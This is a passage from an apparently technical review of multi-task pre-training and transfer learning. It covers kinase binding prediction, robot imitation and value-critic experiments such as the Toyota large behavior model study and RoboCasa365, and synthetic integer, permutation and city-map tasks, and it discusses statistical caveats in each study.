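Millinghoffer, Bolgár and Antal (2026), in *Characterization of Transfer Using Multi-task Learning Curves*, studied transfer within the kinase family in more detail. They used KIBA, which covers 50,522 compounds and 244 kinases but has no measurement for most pairs. They trained one network with a shared hidden layer on all 244 tasks together, and a separate network on each task. They kept molecules with the same core structure together when dividing the data, so the test molecules were less like the training molecules than in FS-Mol.

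With 90% of the data used for training, joint learning significantly improved the AUC on 137 of the 244 tasks and the AUPRC on 94. The researchers did not correct for multiple testing, but chance alone would produce only about a dozen significant results among 244 tests. So even when all the tasks concern the same protein family, a large share show no clear benefit.

To measure how much data from other tasks is worth, Millinghoffer and colleagues trained the networks on increasing amounts of data and fitted a curve to the scores on each target task $i$:

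$$\text{score}_i=c_i-\exp\bigl(b_i-a_i\,n_i-a_{i,\Sigma}\,n_\Sigma\bigr)$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of measurements for the target task and $n_\Sigma$ is the number for all the other tasks. The score approaches a ceiling $c_i$ as data accumulates. The ratio of $a_i$ to $a_{i,\Sigma}$ is the number of measurements on other tasks that help as much as one on the target. If $a_i$ were 0.02 and $a_{i,\Sigma}$ were 0.0001, it would take 200 measurements on other kinases to match one on the target. Another version of the formula adds a term for one chosen source task, to separate its effect from that of the whole collection.

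Tasks that gained more from joint learning also tended to have a larger rise in the fitted ceiling (rank correlation of about 0.5). The gains were almost uncorrelated with changes in $a_i$, the rate at which target data helps. This suggests that joint learning improves the final score more than the speed of reaching it. However, the ceiling is extrapolated from nine data sizes, and the gains were measured near the top of the curve, where differences in the ceiling are bound to matter most.

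The researchers then tried to improve on plain joint learning by grouping kinases according to how an update for one task changed the loss on another, and by using GradNorm, which balances the tasks' gradients. Neither reliably helped. Learning curves took much more computation than these gradient measurements, and the two agreed only weakly about which pairs of tasks help each other. All 244 kinases were in the training data, so the study describes transfer between tasks learned together and provides little direct evidence about adapting to a new protein.

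### Proteins and molecules further from the source tasks

Formont and colleagues tested encoders pre-trained on FS-Mol on two collections made up mainly of kinases but with fewer active molecules, and pre-training still helped a lot. With 16 examples, the quadratic probe scored 0.392 and 0.371, compared with 0.191 and 0.173 for similarity search. It also beat ADKF-IFT and the prototypical network by 0.016 to 0.031.

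On two further collections with different types of protein, no pre-trained method was significantly better than similarity search, and the probes did worse than ADKF-IFT. The abstract omits this result, which appears in the appendix, and states that the simple approach is consistently better under such shifts.

They also simulated screening a library of up to 30,000 molecules for the active ones, often about 1% of the library. Most of the 16 targets were not kinases. The table gives average ranks among six methods.

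| Method | 16 examples | 64 examples | 128 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 3.97 | 3.19 | 2.78 |
| Prototypical network | 3.66 | 3.32 | 3.17 |
| Linear probe | 2.98 | 4.18 | 4.81 |
| Quadratic probe | 2.96 | 3.31 | 3.46 |

The quadratic probe ranks first at 16 examples, and similarity search, which uses no pre-training and so can't be hurt by it, ranks first at 128. The linear model predicts this kind of crossing when a frozen encoder only partly covers the target. The linear probe drops to last place, perhaps because active molecules in these libraries often have little structure in common, so adding one can make a simple classifier worse.

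Chen and colleagues tested four tasks further from the source data, predicting how well molecules bind in a computer simulation, stop bacteria growing, block a coronavirus enzyme and convert light to electricity in a solar cell. They fitted the same Gaussian process to features from each FS-Mol encoder and to plain fingerprints. The multi-task graph network's features gave a higher prediction loss than fingerprints on all four tasks (for example, 3.69 against 1.67 for bacteria and 7.25 against 1.09 for solar cells). ADKF-IFT's features did better than fingerprints on bacteria and solar cells, tied on binding and did worse on the coronavirus enzyme.

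The loss in that test heavily penalises confident mistakes, and an encoder can do badly on it and still be useful for choosing molecules. In a simulated search for the strongest coronavirus inhibitors, the multi-task network's features did better than ADKF-IFT's. Stanley and colleagues warn that a current drug project may be too new for public data to help, and suggest pre-training on a company's own recent assays, which are more likely to resemble assays on its next protein.

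## Robots: blind trials of pre-training on hundreds of tasks

A robotics laboratory can pre-train on recordings of its own robots. To teach a robot a task by imitation, people steer it through the task by remote control, often hundreds of times, while a computer records the camera images and the movements. Researchers call each recording a demonstration and the network that learns to turn images into movements a policy. Demonstrations are slow to collect, so a policy that needed fewer of them for each new task would save a lot of work.

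In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a team at the Toyota Research Institute tested whether multi-task pre-training has this effect, using more careful trials than robotics papers usually report.

### One policy and 1,700 hours of demonstrations

The team pre-trained one policy on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. Its own data made up 545 hours and covered 532 tasks. Most of these hours came from two-armed robots working at a table, and the rest from simulation or from handheld grippers that people used without a robot. The other 1,150 hours came from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection from many laboratories and types of robot. Where a public recording had no written instruction, the team filled in "do something useful".

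The policy receives camera images, the positions of the arms and an instruction. It predicts the next 16 movements, at ten per second. The robot carries out the first eight, and then the policy predicts again. It is a diffusion policy, which means that it produces movements by removing noise. In training, the computer adds random noise $\epsilon$ to a recorded sequence of movements $A$, and the network $\epsilon_\theta$ learns to predict that noise:

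$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\bigl\lVert\,\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(O,\;A+\epsilon,\;k)\,\bigr\rVert^2$$

Here $O$ is the images, arm positions and instruction, and $k$ is the amount of noise. To act, the policy starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until a usable movement is left. All tasks share the whole network, as in instruction tuning, and only the instruction specifies the task.

For each test task, the team fine-tuned a copy of this policy on that task's demonstrations. They compared it with a baseline policy of the same design, trained only on those demonstrations. On real tasks, the baseline trained for 100,000 steps, while the pre-trained policy was fine-tuned for 30,000. The team describes the baseline as trained from scratch, but both policies process images with CLIP, the encoder trained on captioned pictures, so the baseline also starts with general visual features.

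### How the trials worked

Robot trials are easy to bias. The light changes during the day, and a person sets up each scene by hand. Someone who knows which policy is running may place the objects more helpfully or score a near miss more kindly. The team's procedure reduces these risks:

1. The evaluator sets up one starting scene and runs every policy on it before moving to the next scene.
2. The policies run in random order, and the evaluator does not know which one is running.
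3. Before each run, a screen shows the intended scene laid over the live camera image, and the evaluator moves the objects until the two match.

Each policy had 50 runs per task and condition on real robots and 200 in simulation. The study included 1,800 real runs and more than 47,000 simulated ones.

The team measured success rate, which is the share of runs in which the robot finishes the whole task, and task completion, which is the average share of milestones it reaches, such as grasping the apple. If one policy always reaches seven of a task's ten milestones and another always reaches four, both have a success rate of zero, but their task completion is 70% and 40%. On real robots, the evaluators answered yes-or-no questions about each milestone. Other people rechecked about 27% of the runs and found discrepancies in 2.3% of the success judgements and 6.3% of all answers.

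The team compared success rates using a test on paired outcomes that limits the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5%. They compared average task completion using Welch's t-test. When they compared several policies at once, they required stronger evidence for each difference, but they did not correct for the number of tasks.

Fifty runs per policy is a lot in robotics, but it can still be too few to detect useful improvements. If two policies each succeed about half the time, the difference between their measured success rates has a standard error of about 10 points with 50 independent runs each, so a true difference of 10 points would often go undetected. The standard error is 5 points with 200 runs each and 22 points with 10. The team warns that many robotics papers may be measuring noise.

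### Results on unseen tasks

After years of data collection, the team found it hard to invent real-world tasks clearly different from the existing ones, so it designed five long, intricate tasks. In one, the robot cores an apple, takes a knife from a holder, removes its sheath, slices the apple, wipes the knife and puts it back. Others involve setting a breakfast table and installing a bicycle's brake rotor. In simulation, the team added five long tasks in a kitchen not seen in pre-training and three short tasks in familiar scenes.

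The table shows the number of tasks on which the pre-trained and fine-tuned policy was better than the policy trained from scratch by a statistically significant margin. "Changed" means new lighting, camera positions, colours and textures.

| Unseen tasks | Conditions | Higher success rate | Higher task completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five long, real robots | Normal | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Five long, simulated | Normal | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
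| Five long, simulated | Changed | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Three short, simulated | Normal | 2 of 3 | – |
| Three short, simulated | Changed | 3 of 3 | – |

Averaged over tasks, pre-training improved both success rate and task completion, in simulation and on real robots. On individual long tasks, the success rates often do not distinguish the policies, partly because neither policy finished very often. The pre-trained policy sometimes finished setting the breakfast table, which the policy trained from scratch never did in 50 runs. When slicing the apple and installing the rotor, the pre-trained policy completed part of the task in every run, and the policy trained from scratch sometimes completed none of it. Task completion is weaker evidence than success rate, though, because it gives an easy early step the same credit as a hard late one.

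The team also tested policies with fewer target demonstrations. In simulation, it estimates that a pre-trained policy needs less than 30% of the demonstrations that one trained from scratch needs to reach the same score. Pre-trained policies completed more of the task at every amount of data, but success rates differed significantly only when the policies had at least half of the demonstrations. On the breakfast table task, a pre-trained policy with 15% of the demonstrations beat the policy trained from scratch with all of them, though this was a single task and the policy trained from scratch never finished it.

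On tasks already in the pre-training data, the advantage of pre-training was larger when conditions changed. In simulation, the pre-trained and fine-tuned policy was significantly better on 3 of 16 such tasks under normal conditions and on 10 of 16 under changed ones. It was also significantly worse on one task in each condition. It turned a cup upside down in only 33.5% of runs, and in 89 of the 200 runs the robot never left its starting position.

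### More source tasks or more data

To test the effect of the amount of pre-training data, the Toyota team trained four versions of the policy: one on all the data, one on only the team's own data, and two on parts of the team's data covering 50% and 25% of its tasks. The team fine-tuned each version on the five simulated kitchen tasks and measured task completion over 1,000 runs. With 15% of the target demonstrations, all four versions and the policy trained from scratch differed significantly from one another, and every increase in pre-training data improved the score. The public recordings also helped, even though they came from other laboratories and often from other robots. Their benefit was significant with up to half of the target demonstrations but not with all of them, which is consistent with the linear model.

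This experiment cannot separate variety from quantity, because a version with half the tasks also had roughly half the demonstrations. The study has two other weaknesses:

The team trained each policy only once, so the statistical tests cover chance variation between trials of the same trained policy, but not the variation from retraining it with different random weights. With 50 or 200 trials, a lucky training run could look like a reliable improvement. The results agree in direction on many tasks, but the policies for all of them come from the same pre-training run.

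**A scaling error.** The team rescales every movement so that most values lie between −1 and 1, using the range typical of each data source:

$$y=2\,\frac{x-x^{0.02}}{x^{0.98}-x^{0.02}}-1$$

Here $x^{0.02}$ and $x^{0.98}$ are the values that cut off the lowest and highest 2% of movements. If a source's typical range is −10 to 10 centimetres, a movement of 5 centimetres becomes 0.5. With another source's range of −5 to 5, the same movement becomes 1. Because of a mistake in the code, some pre-training examples used the wrong source's range. The team discovered this only after the trials, and repeating them would have cost too much. In a smaller simulated test on familiar tasks, the corrected policy did about as well as the original under normal conditions and better under changed ones. The error affected only pre-training, so it probably made the reported gains smaller.

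### Which source data help

*RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that simulates a robot in 2,500 kitchens, gives better evidence about the composition of the source data. It includes 100 human demonstrations for each of 300 source tasks, about 400 hours in total. Software generated 10,000 demonstrations for each of 60 short tasks, which added about 1,600 hours. The experiments started from GR00T N1.5, a robot model that was already pre-trained, so the baseline is harder to beat than training from scratch.

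The table shows success rates on 16 unseen multi-step tasks in unseen kitchens. The researchers fine-tuned one model on all 16 tasks together.

| Further pre-training | 50 demonstrations per target task | 500 demonstrations per target task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 33.3% |
| 50 tasks, human data | 23.8% | 38.5% |
| 300 tasks, human data | 32.3% | 44.0% |
| 300 tasks, human and generated data | 22.7% | 42.1% |

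After pre-training on human data from 300 tasks, the model did almost as well with 50 demonstrations per target task as the model without this stage did with 500, which is close to a tenfold reduction in demonstrations. The researchers report a reduction of about threefold, averaged over familiar and unseen targets and using the pre-training set with generated data.

Going from 50 source tasks to 300 also meant six times as much data, so this comparison has the same problem as Toyota's. But more data is not enough on its own, because the generated demonstrations increased the hours of source data about fivefold without adding any tasks, and the success rate fell from 32.3% to 22.7%, lower than with 50 tasks of human data. Nasiriany and colleagues attribute the drop to the uneven quality of the generated demonstrations. Another possibility is that so many short tasks crowded out practice at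 long ones, since the success rate fell much less on single-step targets.

Source data need not come from robots. In *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, a follow-up from the Toyota Research Institute, Lin, Arora and colleagues (2026) used a model that could already read text and pictures, with an added part that outputs movements. They trained 89 policies to find out which kinds of data help when mixed with the institute's own robot data, a method called co-training.

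Questions and answers about pictures, written descriptions of what the robot or a person in a video is doing, and recordings from other robots all improved results on unseen tasks. Training on movements converted into short codes did not. None of the additions made a significant difference on familiar tasks, so testing only those would have shown no benefit. Here "unseen" meant new skills with objects and scenes from the training data.

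Lin and colleagues then tested adaptation on three long real-world tasks, such as packing items into a string bag and storing clean dishes. The tasks averaged 13 steps and 93 seconds. Each policy had 200 demonstrations per task and 30 test runs. The policy pre-trained with all the useful additions had a higher average task completion than both a policy trained on one task alone and a policy pre-trained only on the institute's robot data. The comparison with the last policy makes this test more informative than the one in 2025, because it shows that the additional data helped beyond what pre-training on many robot tasks provided.

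Part of the benefit may come from preventing forgetting. Training on robot data alone made the model worse at answering questions about pictures, and mixing such questions into the training largely restored this ability. Mueller and colleagues saw a similar effect when they mixed raw web text into instruction tuning.

### Joint training without fine-tuning

Some robot experiments seem to show the opposite, that training on many tasks hurts. In *HUMANO*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) simulated a humanoid robot and trained GR00T N1.7 on ten basic tasks, such as kicking a ball, pushing a chair and picking up a plate, with 50 demonstrations of each. Ten separate models, one per task, succeeded in 40.4% of runs on average, while one model trained on all ten tasks succeeded in 21.6%. The separate models did better on eight tasks, the joint model did better on kicking the ball, and neither ever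 pressed a button successfully. Each average covers 250 runs, so the gap is too large to be chance variation between runs.

However, this experiment has no unseen task and no second stage. One network had to perform all ten tasks at once, whereas the Toyota study fine-tuned a separate copy for each target task. Without fine-tuning, the Toyota policy also lost its advantage. On familiar tasks, it did about as well as separate policies in simulation but worse on real robots under normal conditions. The Toyota team suspects that the policy's small language encoder made it bad at following instructions, which matters only when one policy has to choose between tasks.

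When Fu and colleagues added a second stage, the result reversed. They pre-trained the same model on all 100 tasks of their benchmark, trained it briefly on the ten basic tasks, and got 54.4%, also higher than the average of the ten separate models. But the 100 tasks included the ten basic ones, so this was a test on familiar tasks. The closest they came to testing transfer was pre-training on SIMPLE, a different collection of humanoid demonstrations. That gave 16.4%, compared with 21.6% for training on the ten tasks alone. The 5-point loss is weak evidence of harm, because it is only about 1.5 standard errors and the model pre-trained on SIMPLE made 5 passes through the target data while the other made 73.

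### Imitating actions and estimating values

The policies above all learned by imitation, and pre-training usually helped them on unseen tasks. It has also helped with imitation on a computer screen. In *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation*, Chandok and Park (2026) pre-trained a network to copy the clicks of simulated annotators on nine tasks. It then reached 76.6% accuracy on a new task from 500 recordings, whereas the same network trained from scratch on 7,800 recordings scored 0%.

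Pre-training worked less well for the critic, a network that learns how good each action is. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, started with a ready-made policy called $\pi_{0.5}$ and let simulated robots improve by trial and error. The critic estimates an action's value, meaning the reward the robot can expect if it takes that action and then carries on as usual. In their simplest method, the policy stays fixed. It proposes 32 movements, and the robot carries out the one with the highest estimated value. The critic trains on the results after each round of 20 attempts per task.

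Korniak and colleagues pre-trained a critic on 64 tasks, picking up eight kinds of object in each of eight scenes. They then continued its training on new scenes and objects, and trained a second critic from random weights for comparison. The pre-trained critic began with a much higher success rate, but one round later the randomly initialised critic had caught up, and it stayed ahead from then on. The curves are averages over three training runs. In the linear model, a pre-trained encoder can fall behind like this if it stays frozen, but this critic was free to keep learning. The researchers suggest that it may have lost some of its ability to learn, and they leave the cause to future work.

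The way a critic learns offers another explanation. In imitation, the right answer for each image is the movement that a person made, and it stays the same throughout training. A critic's training target depends partly on its own estimates:

$$Q(s,a)\ \leftarrow\ r+\gamma\,V(s')$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the estimated value of action $a$ in situation $s$, $r$ is the immediate reward, $V(s')$ is the estimated value of the situation that follows, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1. Suppose a critic has learned from boxes that a certain grip is worth 0.8, but on a knife the grip usually slips and is worth only 0.2. With $\gamma=0.99$ and no reward until the object is in the air, the movement leading up to that grip gets a target of 0.79 instead of about 0.2. The mistake spreads to earlier movements until enough failed attempts correct it. The critic is also used to choose which movements the robot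 tries, so its mistakes affect the data it learns from next. A critic with random weights makes mistakes as well, but it has no strong estimates from other objects that training must undo.

The two kinds of experiment also differ in what pre-training could add. Korniak and colleagues' critic takes its description of the scene from $\pi_{0.5}$, which had already trained on many tasks, so even the critic with random weights had good shared features to work with. What the pre-trained critic had learned from its 64 tasks was closer to a head, which developers usually discard, than to an encoder. In the Toyota study, by contrast, the policy trained from scratch had general visual features but had to learn from the target demonstrations how to turn them into movements. No experiment has yet separated these explanations.

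Value estimates can still transfer to new tasks if the robot uses them without further training. As the number of training tasks grew from 1 to 144, the methods with a critic went from doing worse than $\pi_{0.5}$ on unseen objects to beating it by up to 39 points. Imitating only the robot's own successful attempts generalised much less. Transfer depended on how similar the tasks were. A critic trained on spatulas helped with knives more than one trained on boxes did. On LIBERO, a benchmark whose tasks have less in common, training on up to 64 tasks brought no improvement on unseen ones.

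## Small synthetic worlds where the tasks can be controlled

The robot experiments could not fully separate the effect of the number of source tasks from that of the amount of data, because each added task usually brought its own demonstrations. Researchers can avoid this by generating the tasks with a program, which supplies as many correctly labelled examples as they want. They can then add tasks while holding the number of training steps fixed, or remove one task and see what changes.

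Meng and colleagues built two collections of such tasks, IntWorld on whole numbers and PermWorld on permutations (reorderings of the numbers 1 to $n$). They trained transformers with four layers and roughly three million weights on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 tasks from one collection, with each larger set containing the smaller ones. Every network trained for 20,000 steps on batches of 64, or about 1.3 million examples, which works out to about 160,000 examples per task with eight tasks and 80,000 with sixteen. Each result is an average over three training runs.

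### One related task

The integer source tasks include addition, remainders, greatest common divisors, reversing a number's digits and "successor" (given 247, answer 248). The researchers kept four related tasks out of pre-training, including "predecessor" (given 247, answer 246). They fine-tuned all of each network's weights on 20 examples of a held-out task and counted an answer as correct only if it matched exactly.

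| Source tasks | Successor included | Predecessor, 20 examples | Predecessor, 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | – | 0% | 14.8% |
| 4 | no | 0.3% | – |
| 8 | yes | 72.2% | 98.0% |
| The same 8 without successor | no | 16.6% | – |
| 16 | yes | 21.0% | 82.9% |
| 16, with twice the training | yes | 36.1% | – |

Most of the jump between four and eight tasks depends on successor, so the task counts alone don't establish a threshold like the 15 datasets proposed for language encoders. Removing successor lowers the score by 56 points, much more than the variation between runs (standard deviations of 10.5 and 13.2 points). The seven remaining tasks each got slightly more training, so less practice on them can't explain the drop. A network that can do successor probably already copies the number and changes its last digit, so for the target task it only has to learn to change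 that digit the other way. In the linear model, too, a source task helps only if it uses a feature that the target needs.

Pre-training on sixteen tasks gave lower predecessor accuracy than pre-training on eight, even though successor was still among them. This was partly because each task got half the training. Accuracy on addition, a source task, fell from 86.0% with eight tasks to 34.6% with sixteen, so the network learned skills poorly from the larger mixture. Doubling the training restored the number of examples per task, but predecessor accuracy recovered only to 36%. The remaining gap may come from the eight extra tasks. In the linear model, the encoder error is $kd/(nT)$, so if the new tasks need new features and $k$ doubles, the error doubles for the same total amount of data.

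The other held-out tasks gained little. With eight source tasks and 20 examples, accuracy was 8.2% on modular addition (add two numbers, then take the remainder), 0.85% on least common multiples and zero on sorting a list. Sorting stayed below 1% even with 100 examples. These tasks are also related to some of the source tasks, but they require the network to combine skills. The least common multiple of two numbers, for example, is their product divided by their greatest common divisor. Twenty examples are apparently too few to teach that combination, especially when the network already multiplies badly.

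Networks can combine skills when tasks share a structure. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025) trained a transformer on about 122 tasks, where each task was to decide whether a particular 7 of 15 bits had an odd sum. The transformer wrote out its intermediate steps and solved about 6,400 unseen tasks of this kind with over 95% accuracy.

Other synthetic experiments also suggest that transfer depends on how related the tasks are. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) found that networks trained on many tasks reuse the same internal computations across them. According to the summary in *Compositional meta-learning through probabilistic task inference* (2025), a network learns a new task much faster if the task relies on one of these existing computations. *Extrapolation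 by Association* (2025) found that practising long inputs on one task helped a network handle long inputs on another only when the two tasks were related.

The number of tasks matters more in some experiments on in-context learning. In *Learning to grok* (2024), a transformer was trained on modular arithmetic tasks, and its accuracy on unseen ones depended mainly on the number of training tasks. When there were few, it memorised them and picked the one that fitted the examples, but when there were too many to store, it had to work out the rule from the examples. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning…*, found a similar change in regression. A network trained on 32 tasks did poorly on new ones, while one trained on about 33,000 matched ridge regression. In these studies all the tasks belong to one family and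 differ only in their numbers, so every source task is closely related to the target, unlike factorials in a mixture meant for predecessor.

### The learning rate on permutations

The permutation tasks cover 32 properties, such as the number of descents, which are places where the next number is smaller. For example, the permutation [3,1,4,2] has two descents. Meng and colleagues split the properties into two pools of 16. They pre-trained each network on tasks from one pool, then fine-tuned it on four properties from the other, with 20 examples of each.

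At first, pre-training seemed useless. Accuracy rose from 16.6% with one source task to 33.6% with sixteen, but a network with random weights scored 34.3%. The pre-trained networks had used a learning rate of 0.00001 and the random ones a rate of 0.0003. At equal rates, pre-training gave the gains of 11.7 and 3.0 points mentioned earlier:

| Learning rate | Random weights | 16 source tasks | Gain (points) |
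|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | about 22% | 33.6% | 11.7 |
| 0.0003 | 34.3% | about 37% | 3.0 |

The entries marked "about" are approximate because they combine test accuracies with validation gains. The original comparison compared the top score for sixteen tasks with the bottom score for random weights, so it used the rate that suited the pre-trained network less.

The gain of 11.7 points, by contrast, overstates the benefit. Fine-tuning lasted only 200 steps, and at the small learning rate a network with random weights barely moves from where it started. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) found the same pattern with images, where training from random weights generally worked best at higher learning rates and always benefited from more steps, unlike fine-tuning. Both permutation networks do better at the larger rate, so 3.0 points is the fairer estimate. Its standard deviation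 over three replicates is 1.7 points, so it is weak evidence of a benefit.

All these scores are also low. Always giving the most common answer for each property would score 32.8% across the held-out properties, and only the 37% entry is clearly better than that. The rise from one source task to sixteen may be mostly due to the network learning which answers are common.

Meng and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001 for every network in the integer experiment and have not yet tested others, so the 0% result for random weights may be too low. The effect of removing successor is more reliable because it compares two pre-trained networks.

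Researchers also cannot solve the problem by finding one good learning rate for fine-tuning. In *Rethinking the Hyperparameters for Fine-tuning*, Li, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020) adapted an image network pre-trained on ImageNet to seven datasets. Turning off momentum, which carries part of each training step into the next and so makes the steps effectively larger, cut the error on dog breeds from 17.2% to 11.0% but raised the error on aircraft from 17.6% to 20.6%. ImageNet contains many dogs, so the network needed only small changes for the dog-breed task. A study that varies the relatedness of the source tasks at a fixed learning rate may therefore partly measure how well that rate suits each pairing of source and target tasks.

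Some gains hold across learning rates. *Mashup Learning* (2026) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter language model, starting from a combination of earlier fine-tuned versions. This gained 1.5 to 2 points over ordinary fine-tuning at all five learning rates tested, though the largest rate was only ten times the smallest.

### What a probe finds and what fine-tuning can use

Meng and colleagues also measured what the networks' features contain. They froze each network and fitted a linear probe, which predicts the answer to a held-out task from a weighted sum of the features. The probe's score, $R^2$, is the share of the variation in the answers that it predicts.

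On integers, $R^2$ rose from 0.20 with one source task to 0.37 with sixteen. Sixteen tasks were the best preparation by this measure, but eight did far better on predecessor with 20 examples. The two measurements differ in how much target data they use. The permutation probes, for example, used 4,096 labelled permutations to fit 256 weights. In the linear model, the head error is $k/m$, which would be below 0.1 with that many examples but above 10 with 20, so a feature can be present and still be too hard to find with a few-shot support set.

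A probe can also succeed without any help from pre-training. On permutations, $R^2$ was 0.31 with eight source tasks and 0.30 with sixteen, but a network with random weights gave 0.215, slightly more than a network trained on one task. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) reports a more extreme case in large language models, where probes for one of the properties tested scored 0.72 to 0.74 on trained models and 0.68 to 0.69 on untrained copies. Random layers mix the input in many ways, and some of the mixtures are useful to a probe. Meng and colleagues report the random-weight baseline only for permutations, so it is unclear how much of the 0.37 on integers comes from training.

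A model's features may contain information that a probe fails to find. In *PermuFormer*, a linear probe can read a permutation's length (the number of pairs that are out of order) from the model's features as soon as the model has processed the question. The probe can't yet read the length's parity (whether it is odd or even), although this follows directly from the length. Parity is not a weighted sum of anything simple, and the probe finds it only once the model has written out intermediate steps.

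### PermuFormer: 306 tasks

PermuFormer has 75 million weights and was trained on about 40 million examples of 306 tasks, all involving permutations of 2 to 11 numbers. Thirty tasks translate between six ways of writing a permutation, 192 compute a property of a permutation, and 84 combine or compare permutations.

The paper then tests PermuFormer on unseen tasks. In two of them, the model must decide whether a permutation avoids a pattern. A permutation contains the pattern 231, for instance, if three of its numbers, read from left to right, are in the order middle, largest, smallest. In another task, mHeight, the model must find the largest gap within occurrences of the pattern 3412, which it learned to detect in pre-training. In the research-level tasks, it predicts numbers that arise in multiplying Schubert polynomials, and the degree and coefficients of Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials. Both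 kinds of polynomial matter in geometry and algebra, and neither prediction has a simple general formula.

The four alternatives are the same network with random weights, Pythia (a general language model of similar size), a small ordinary network, and logistic regression with the permutation properties from PermuFormer's pre-training as inputs. The table averages accuracy over the six ways of writing a permutation.

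| Target task | Training examples | PermuFormer | Same network, random weights | Best other alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids 231 | 241 | 94.7 | 89.1 | 95.2 (logistic regression) |
| Avoids 1342 | 477 | 86.7 | 78.3 | 72.6 (Pythia) |
| mHeight | 1,216 | 92.8 | 79.3 | 84.3 (logistic regression) |
| Schubert numbers | 150,243 | 86.3 | 69.6 | 82.1 (small network) |
| Kazhdan–Lusztig degree | 31,689 | 62.2 | 42.2 | 58.1 (logistic regression) |
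| Kazhdan–Lusztig, coefficient of $q$ | 27,740 | 83.9 | 66.0 | 65.3 (logistic regression) |
| Kazhdan–Lusztig, coefficient of $q^4$ | 8,376 | 65.9 | 63.8 | 64.4 (Pythia) |

(The main text gives different sizes for two of the training sets, 12,159 for mHeight and 103,139 for the Schubert numbers.)

PermuFormer has a higher average than the same network with random weights on every target, including those with tens of thousands of examples. Most of these tests are not few-shot, so they show that the gain can persist even when data is plentiful, if the problem is hard. The gain is small on the coefficient of $q^4$, perhaps because the network doesn't learn the necessary features from any source task.

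The averages obscure several cases where PermuFormer does worse than an alternative. On the 231 pattern, logistic regression beats it with four of the six ways of writing a permutation and ties with a fifth. So for an easy target with 241 examples, logistic regression on a list of known properties works as well as a pre-trained network. With one-line notation, the plain list of numbers that most people would try first, PermuFormer loses to at least one alternative on four of the nine unseen targets. On mHeight, the network with random weights scores 98.9% and PermuFormer 95.4%, and on the Kazhdan–Lusztig degree, Pythia scores 73.4% and PermuFormer 65.1%.

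Much of PermuFormer's advantage is that it works well even with awkward notation. On mHeight, the network with random weights ranges from 55% to 99% depending on how the permutation is written, while PermuFormer stays between 85% and 96%. This helps a mathematician who doesn't know which notation suits a problem, but the gain would be smaller for a researcher who can try all six notations.

Here too, tuning the learning rate for each model might change some of the closer results. PermuFormer and its copy with random weights both used a learning rate of 0.0001, and Pythia used a rate twenty times smaller because larger ones made its training unstable.

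### Seven tasks about 5,075 cities

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, asked whether different tasks lead networks to represent the world in the same way. His world consists of 5,075 real cities on a flat map. The network receives only an arbitrary code for each city, not its position, and learns seven tasks whose answers depend on the positions. The tasks include finding the distance between two cities, finding the angle formed by three, and determining whether the line between two cities crosses the line between two others.

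To compare networks, Park used centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 that is high when two networks treat the same pairs of cities as similar. Networks trained on one task differed a lot, with scores as low as 0.48. The average rose to about 0.85 when each network trained on two or three tasks, even if the two networks had no task in common. All networks trained on 42 million rows, so longer training does not explain the change, although networks with more tasks saw more distinct examples. Joint training also directly helped with the line-crossing task, which no network learned alone but every network learned when it was paired with another task.

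Meng and colleagues found less alignment between their permutation networks. Pairs trained on directly related properties had an average score of 0.14, and other pairs averaged 0.09. Training each network on four properties raised the scores, but having more related properties across the two networks did not consistently raise them. A likely reason for the lower alignment is that all of Park's tasks depend on the same two hidden numbers, a city's coordinates, while the permutation properties depend on many different aspects of the list.

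To test adaptation, Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic Ocean, which he called Atlantis. He fine-tuned the network trained on all seven tasks with 100,000 examples of one task involving the new cities. If the network represents a new city's location correctly, it should be able to do the other six tasks for that city too. After fine-tuning on angles, the network could do all the tasks for the new cities to a significant degree, but after fine-tuning on distances, it could do only the distance task for them.

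Combining tasks did not solve this. Park fine-tuned on each of the 21 pairs of tasks and expected each pair to do about as well as the better of its two tasks, but pairs that included distance often did worse. When he used a linear probe to read the positions of the Atlantis cities from the network's features, the errors were nearly ten times larger after fine-tuning that included distance. Atlantis's location did not cause these errors, since a network that saw Atlantis from the start of pre-training placed its cities as accurately as the others.

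Park calls distance a "divergent" task because a network trained on distance alone learns features unlike those learned from the other tasks. He suggests that fine-tuning on such a task stores new cities in a part of the network that the other tasks don't use. His evidence is a correlation, and distance is the only divergent task in the experiment. A network twice as wide showed the same problem, so lack of capacity is probably not the cause.

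This experiment tests new entities rather than new tasks. The network could already compute distances and angles, and had to learn where 100 unfamiliar cities are. The law firm's equivalent would be to teach the model about a new kind of contract using one familiar question, then ask it the other familiar questions about that contract. Park's result therefore doesn't show that a network adapts badly to an unseen task, and with 100,000 examples it isn't a few-shot result. But it does show that a well-organised set of features can be hard to update consistently.

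### How far the results carry over

These exact numbers probably apply only to networks of this size and training length. The network trained on sixteen integer tasks got only a third of its addition problems right, a limit that a large model would not have. With more training, it might catch up with the network trained on eight.

Longer training on the source tasks can reduce their benefit, though. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trained language models on simple generated tasks before ordinary text. For two of the three tasks analysed, the benefit was largest when the model had learned the task moderately well and shrank with further training, while for sorting it kept growing.

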